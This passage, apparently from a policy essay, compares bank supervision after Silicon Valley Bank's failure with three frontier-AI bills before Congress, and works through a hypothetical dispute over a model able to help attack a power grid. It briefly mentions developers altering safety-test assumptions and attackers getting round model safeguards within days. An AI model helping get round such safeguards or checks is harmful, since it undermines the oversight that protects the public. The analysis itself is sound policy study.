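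*The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the blog bankregblog, calls the conclusions about this change of attitude the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. Michael Barr, who led the review, had replaced Randal Quarles as the Fed's vice chair for supervision in July 2022. He was therefore criticizing a predecessor's policies, although the memorandum stalled under his own leadership. The dates of the findings are much firmer evidence than the explanation for the delay.

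A fixed rule did not catch the problem either. Since 1991, US law has required supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank stayed above those levels until it failed, because the calculation left out most of the losses on bonds it had not yet sold. When the bank breached its own interest rate limits, it changed the assumptions in its model, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. An AI developer could change the assumptions in a safety test in the same way.

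In the compliance rule C < pS + F, formal orders gave supervisors a large S, but p depended on whether anyone was willing to use them. An AI agency could make it harder for its officials to delay. For example, if a serious finding stayed open for 30 days, the agency's head could be required to issue an order or explain in writing why not, with a copy to Congress.

### Bank supervision since 2023

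Barr promised faster and more forceful supervision after the failure. Policy reversed under Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in June 2025. That November the Fed told examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026.

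Large banks' parent companies are rated on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Under another change that month, a company can count as well managed even if one of the three ratings is in the milder "deficient" category. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had one such rating in August 2022, so it would probably have kept its well-managed status under the new rule.

Supporters of the changes can also cite this case. Examiners sent the bank dozens of findings, many about its internal processes, but did not issue one about interest rate risk, which contributed most to its failure, until November 2022. A shorter list might have drawn attention to that risk sooner. But examiners who must show that a risk is serious before writing to a bank may wait for more evidence, and such delay was already a problem in 2022. The reversal within three years of the failure also shows that statutory powers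 do not keep supervision steady, since a new vice chair can make it stricter or more lenient without any change in the law.

### Principles and close supervision

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, is the best-developed academic case for treating AI developers somewhat like banks. It distinguishes rules, which specify exactly what a company must do, such as running a named test and staying below a set score, from principles, which set an aim and let the company choose the method, such as a duty to keep a model from helping people make biological weapons.

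*From Principles to Rules* argues that regulators should start with binding high-level principles and closely supervise how developers follow them. Nobody yet understands the risks well, safety methods are immature, and developers are best placed to improve them. A detailed rule might therefore require a test that is useless a year later. The paper expects more principles to become rules as methods mature. It also urges governments to build expertise quickly, because a principle means little if officials can't judge whether a company has met it.

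The ban on unsafe and unsound banking is such a principle. Its vagueness lets supervisors deal with risks legislators did not foresee, but it also gives a cautious official a reason to wait, because there is no clear point at which a practice becomes unsafe. A developer could exploit the same vagueness by offering a new argument each time its evaluators object. For the most dangerous capabilities, a principle probably needs at least one fixed rule, such as a ban on release while a serious test failure remains unresolved.

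### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December 2026. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, where promoting the industry could conflict with safety. They would also let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force.

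| Bill | Who checks the models | Main power over developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards and power to block a release | Discussion draft, December 2 |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private organizations | Approval required before release | Introduced December 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private organizations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |

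The SAFE AI Act is the closest to bank supervision. Its evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use and before release, so they would cover unreleased models that can already help build their successors. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

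The bill has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. At Z.ai's recent pace of 59 days between versions, a developer could release nine models in that time.

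Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in his September piece, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. Republican Jay Obernolte co-led the July version, which would have barred states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. The revised bill drops that bar, and Obernolte is not formally attached to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups had told Senate leaders in September that transparency would not be enough without binding federal standards. The revised bill does not meet that demand.

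The government might also lack the staff to do the supervising. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text established the responsible official, an under secretary for AI security, in a single line of its definitions. Bank supervision has thousands of examiners and a budget that does not depend on Congress's yearly spending bills, while CAISI has $10 million.

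Developers also have their own ideas about reserve powers. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

### Private supervisors

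Two of the three bills would rely mainly on private organizations to check developers. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticized informal licensing, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models. A private body could pay market salaries and update its standards faster than an agency can write rules.

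The July version of the FRONTIER Act made verification compulsory, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It gave legal protection to verifiers instead of developers, so people injured in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct. This might persuade organizations to become verifiers, since one disaster could otherwise bankrupt them, but it also removes a strong financial reason to be careful.

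Developers would choose and hire their own verifiers. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked the rating. The July bill tried to limit the damage by letting the government revoke a verifier's license and by requiring Congress's audit office to report every year on verifiers' independence. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, even though the developer was paying it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

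### A dispute three weeks before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on October 22. On October 1, testers find that it can plan and carry out an attack on a regional power grid. The developer replies that the testers used a version without safeguards and that the public version would refuse. The testers think a skilled attacker could get around the safeguards within days. Both positions are reasonable, and settling the disagreement would take more tests.

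Under pure guidance, an official could call the developer that afternoon and ask for a delay or a limited release to trusted partners. The developer could refuse, and the model would then come out on October 22 unless officials found some other power to use, such as another export order. Nobody could appeal, and people served by that power grid would probably learn of the dispute only if the company announced it or someone leaked it.

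If the law requires approval before release, the model stays off the market until the regulator decides, even though the experts still disagree. The wait depends on the statute and the regulator's staff. If the developer applied on September 1 and the law allowed 60 days, it could wait until October 31. The law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If the model is then approved automatically, the developer benefits from prolonging the argument, but if it is refused automatically, an understaffed office can keep a safe model off the market by not acting.

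The developer could challenge a refusal in court, but the case might outlast the model's commercial life. The public would at least know that the model lacked approval, though perhaps not why. The main cost comes from delaying models that turn out to be harmless. If 20 models a year each waited an extra month, at the $400 million a month used in earlier examples, the delays would cost $8 billion. Requiring approval might still be worth that if it prevented a large disaster, but supervision would be cheaper if it stopped the same dangerous models without delaying the others.

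Supervision starts before October 1, because evaluators inside the company have been watching the model during training and may have raised the problem in August. They send the company a private finding that sets out what it must fix before release. If the company still refuses, the agency turns to its formal powers. The emergency section in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how that could work:

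1. The Commerce Secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem and respond. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
2. On October 15 the Secretary issues a provisional order blocking the release. Congress must get a copy by October 18.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. If it does so on October 17, the Secretary must rule by November 16 and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
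4. If the ruling comes on November 16, the provisional order lapses on November 23 unless the Secretary has issued a final order by then.
5. A final order issued on November 23 lasts until February 21. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The Secretary would have to publish the final order, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but not the provisional one. The public might therefore hear nothing from the government for more than seven weeks after the test. The developer could not normally go to court until the final order, which would come about a month after the planned release date.

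| | Pure guidance | Approval before release | Supervision with reserve powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | The regulator | Supervisors and the developer at first, then the Commerce Secretary |
| How fast | Hours or days | Up to 60 days in this example | Days for a finding or a provisional order |
| Who can appeal | Nobody | The developer, in court | The developer, at a hearing and later in court |
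| What the public learns | What the company announces | Whether the model has approval | The final order, with redactions |

Under the July text, the Secretary could issue these orders only after finding a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that helped attack a regional grid could meet that test, but one that helped thousands of criminals steal small sums might not. In the second case, officials would have only the private finding to rely on.

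The text also made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could have used an export order like the one Anthropic received in June only by giving another reason. That limit would make the government's threats more predictable, and companies would know which official could carry them out.

Penalties for breaking an order would reach $10 million per violation per day. A developer that would lose $400 million from a month's delay might break the order, pay $300 million in fines for a single continuing violation, and still save money. But the bill also made willful violations a crime, and executives would be less willing to risk prosecution than a fine.

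The order would probably have most of its effect before anyone issued it. Suppose the developer could fix the safeguards in two weeks and release the model on November 5. If it fought the order instead, it might have to wait for a ruling on November 16 to release the model even if it won, and much longer if it lost. Fixing the safeguards would be quicker, so the developer would have reason to do it as long as it believed the Secretary would sign the order.
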